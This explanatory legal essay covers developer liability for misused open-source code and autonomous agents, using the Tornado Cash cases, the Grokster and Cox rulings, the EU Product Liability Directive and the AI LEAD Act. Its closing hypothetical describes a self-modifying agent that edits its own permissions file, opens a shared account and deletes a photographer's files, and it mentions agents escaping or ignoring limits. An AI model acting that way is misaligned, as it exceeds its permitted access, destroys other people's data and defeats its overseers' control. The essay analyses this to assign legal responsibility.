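The leading test of whether authors must answer for other people's use of open-source code concerns cryptocurrency. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a program that hides where digital money came from. Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev, Roman Semenov and others uploaded it in 2019 to Ethereum, a shared public ledger that can also run small programs called smart contracts. Anyone can see payments on Ethereum, so a person who learns who owns an address can follow that owner's money. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024) explains how Tornado Cash prevents this:

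1. A user sends a fixed sum, such as 100 units of Ethereum's currency, to a pool that holds other people's deposits of the same size.
2. The user receives a secret key.
3. Later, the user presents the key and the program automatically pays 100 units to a new address.
4. Observers can see every deposit and withdrawal, but if enough people use the pool, they can't tell which ones belong together.

The developers could change the pools until 2020, when they gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. The ceremony made at least 20 smart contracts immutable, so nobody could alter or remove them. The developers kept working on other parts, including a registry of relayers. For a fee, relayers pay the network fee on a user's withdrawal so that this payment doesn't reveal the link between the two addresses.

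#### The sanctions and *Van Loon*

Some people used Tornado Cash for ordinary privacy. One donated to Ukraine's war effort through it because he feared that Russian hackers would target him. North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money. On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury's sanctions office blacklisted the Tornado Cash website, a donation address and 37 smart contracts, prohibiting dealings with them.

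Six Tornado Cash users sued over the sanctions, and on 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled in their favour. The sanctions law lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest, and the judges held that property must be something a person can own. Nobody could own the immutable contracts, because nobody could change them, delete them or keep anyone else from using them. The judges also noted that the sanctions hadn't stopped the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money. The Treasury lifted all the Tornado Cash sanctions in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*.

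*Van Loon* interprets one statute from 1977, which the judges suggested Congress might update, so the ruling doesn't establish that governments can't regulate open-source code. It also applies poorly to agents, because each copy of a scaffold runs on a computer whose owner can change that copy or switch it off.

The ruling does give developers a worrying incentive to give up control of their code. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that developers who keep the ability to upgrade their smart contracts may leave those contracts open to sanctions. If liability depends on control, an author is safest after giving up the power to stop the program. This would reward developers for releasing self-modifying agents they cannot stop, the design that people worried about losing control of AI fear most.

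#### The case against Storm

Prosecutors had charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023, before the Fifth Circuit ruled, and continued the case against Storm after the ruling. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) describes the trial as a test of whether developers can be criminally liable for what other people do with their software. On 6 August 2025, a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors couldn't agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions.

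The prosecution relied on much more than the publication of code. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, says in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* that Storm and his partners paid for critical infrastructure, advertised untraceable transactions and cashed out more than $12 million. Storm also knew about particular thefts, including the Ronin hack, which sent hundreds of millions of dollars through Tornado Cash. He kept the service going after the FBI publicly blamed a North Korean group for that hack. His knowledge mattered because the jury convicted him under a provision on moving money that the defendant knows comes from crime, or that is meant to support it.

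The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports Storm, summarises his defence in *U.S. v. Storm* (2026). Storm's lawyers argued that the developers never held users' money, couldn't control the pools and had made no agreement with any criminal. In September 2025 they asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him despite the verdict, on the grounds that failing to prevent a bad act isn't the same as agreeing to assist it.

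Failla heard arguments on 9 April 2026. According to DL News, many of her questions were about whether merely keeping Tornado Cash running or releasing software updates was a crime. Her answer will matter to maintainers of other software, since most of them release updates and some pay for a website. She had not ruled by late August, when The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reported that Storm's second trial, on the two unresolved charges, would start on 26 April 2027. Those charges carry up to 40 years in prison.

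People who run a mixing service have a weaker defence than people who only write the software. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated another mixer. But the court decided the appeal on where the trial took place and on the evidence linking Sterlingov to the service, so the ruling doesn't settle how courts should treat software authors.

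Someone who runs an agent on a paid server, keeps a share of the revenue and continues to serve a customer known to be breaking into computers is much more like Storm than someone who posts an agent and fixes its bugs. Prosecutors would still need to charge that operator with a different offence from Storm's, because no American law requires a licence to operate a software agent.

Congress has considered protecting developers. The House passed the CLARITY Act, a broad bill on cryptocurrency markets, by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025, and members of both parties introduced a bill in February 2026 to shield code developers from prosecution, according to Crypto Valley Journal. The DeFi Education Fund warned in a court filing that if Storm's conviction stands, the government could prosecute any developer whose code others misuse. That warning overstates the risk, because much of the evidence concerned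 money, promotion and what Storm knew. A law that only narrowed the rules on transmitting money would not protect a maintainer whose agent damages a server.

### Promoting a tool for harm

Copyright law has a more developed rule about people who supply tools that others misuse. Film and music companies sued Grokster and StreamCast, which gave away file-sharing programs. A study done for the plaintiffs found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted. In its 2005 opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, the Supreme Court held that anyone who distributes a tool with the aim of promoting copyright infringement is liable when users infringe, a rule lawyers call inducement.

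The Court inferred unlawful intent from the companies' behaviour. Both courted former users of Napster, a service that record companies had sued over the same kind of copying, and StreamCast's chief technology officer said the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued". Neither company tried to filter out copyrighted files. Both sold advertising that earned more when people used the programs more, though the Court said this alone would not have proved unlawful intent.

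On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court limited suppliers' liability for their users' copyright infringement in Cox v. Sony. A jury had ordered Cox, an internet provider, to pay $1 billion because it kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally. The Court unanimously threw out the verdict. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a supplier is now liable only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to it, and that knowing some customers will infringe isn't enough.

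Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to ruling out other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting. Her objection matters outside copyright, where courts still use that older doctrine. Under it, a person is generally liable only if they knowingly and substantially helped with a wrong.

If courts applied the *Cox* rule to agents, the author of a general-purpose scaffold would be protected from liability even if they knew that some criminals used it, but not if they advertised it for breaking into company networks. Boasting in a README that the agent "ignores every limit" is harder to classify, because it promotes a loss of control without encouraging any particular wrongful act. Storm's lawyers have cited *Cox* to Failla, but prosecutors can answer that it is a civil copyright case and that Congress made knowledge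 part of the crime of transmitting illegal money.

Liability for inducement is a sensible way to punish people who market attack tools, and it would not affect most open-source authors. But it does little about accidents, such as a hobbyist's agent escaping overnight, because nobody encouraged the escape and neither the hobbyist nor the code's author wanted it.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

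The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. It treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it online. It covers products marketed after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament, while rules from 1985 still cover older ones.

Like the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a volunteer's scaffold into a product, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for the scaffold's defects. The exclusion applies only to the directive's no-fault liability, so national law may still allow a negligence claim against the volunteer. If a foundation neglected its duties as an open-source steward, a claimant could use that as evidence against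 it.

Under the directive's recitals, "mere source code" is information, not a product. This distinction is hard to apply to agents written in languages such as Python, because users typically run the source files directly. A company that sells such an agent would probably still be liable, since the directive is meant to cover harm that software causes when it runs.

Sellers of self-modifying code can still be liable for harm it causes after it changes. When judges decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. The recitals explain that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. The manufacturer also can't avoid liability by using an "as is" clause, listing every conceivable danger or blaming a hacker who exploited the defect. If technical complexity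 makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the injured person only has to show that one is likely, and the manufacturer must then disprove it.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. It excludes property they use exclusively for work and data they use even partly for work. A company whose server an agent damages would have to rely on other laws.

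### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would put much more pressure on hobbyists. It would let injured people sue AI developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. Liability for such a defect would be strict, so a developer could lose despite having taken "all possible care".

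The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system for their own use or someone else's. It has no exemption for unpaid work or open source. Its definition of an AI system includes any tool that can facilitate actions using "algorithmic or computational methods", so a scaffold might qualify even without a model. Strict liability depends on the product's condition at the time of "sale or distribution", and a free download could count as distribution.

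Under the bill, a developer wouldn't be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, defined as a deliberate change by the user that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. An agent's edit to itself probably wouldn't qualify, because the user didn't make it and the developer expected the agent to make edits. The developer of a self-modifying agent could therefore have less protection than the developer of an ordinary one.

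Developers also couldn't use licence terms to waive the rights the bill would create. Foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before making a product available there, which a student abroad is unlikely to do before posting code on GitHub. The bill would also apply to harm from before it became law if the lawsuit began afterwards, so deleting a repository now would not remove the risk from copies already in use.

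The bill's findings state that it doesn't affect expressive speech, but a court could disagree when the product is published source code. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined as sponsors in March 2026. PolicyRisk lists no roll-call votes on the bill, which will lapse with the others in January unless Congress passes it first.

### Who pays when an agent rewrites its limits

Suppose an unpaid maintainer posts a self-modifying scaffold under the MIT licence. A file lists the folders and accounts the agent may use, but the agent can edit that file. A user connects the scaffold to an open-weight model, asks the agent to free up storage space and leaves it running unattended overnight. The agent adds a shared account to the list, opens it with a saved password and deletes a photographer's files. Restoring them costs $8,000, of which $3,000 is for family pictures and $5,000 for clients' pictures.

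The table also shows what would happen if a company had sold the same agent. The EU row covers a case in which everyone involved is in the EU and the sums are in euros.

| Law | Unpaid maintainer | Company selling the agent | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| American negligence law | Possibly a share | Possibly a larger share | Probably most or all |
| *Cox* rule, if courts applied it to agents | Nothing | Nothing, unless it promoted break-ins | Not affected |
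| EU directive | Nothing | 3,000 | Nothing |
| AI LEAD Act, if passed | Up to 8,000 | Up to 8,000 | Up to 8,000 if the developer can't pay |

Under American negligence law, the photographer has a good claim against the user, who left an agent running unattended with access to someone else's files. The claim against the maintainer depends on the editable limits file. If a jury found the maintainer 20% responsible, the maintainer would owe $1,600 in a state that divides damages by fault. Some states would let the photographer collect the full amount from either of them. GitHub would probably owe nothing, because Section 230 protects hosts.

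The EU directive wouldn't make the maintainer liable, because the code is free and non-commercial, or the user, who didn't supply a product to anyone. The photographer would need a fault-based claim against either of them under national law. Under the directive, the company that sold the agent would have to pay for the family pictures but not the clients' pictures, which are professional data. It couldn't argue that the defect arose after the sale, because the agent could already edit its own limits at that time.

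Under the AI LEAD Act, the photographer could argue that a locked file was a reasonable alternative design and that leaving it open made the agent unreasonably dangerous. The maintainer could then owe the full $8,000. If the maintainer were bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the user could have to pay instead.

The maintainer and the user probably wouldn't face prosecution, since neither knew that the agent would enter the account. In practice, the photographer would seek compensation from the user first, whom they know and whose home insurance might cover the loss. Suing a maintainer in another state could easily cost more than $8,000, so the maintainer might never hear about the deleted pictures.
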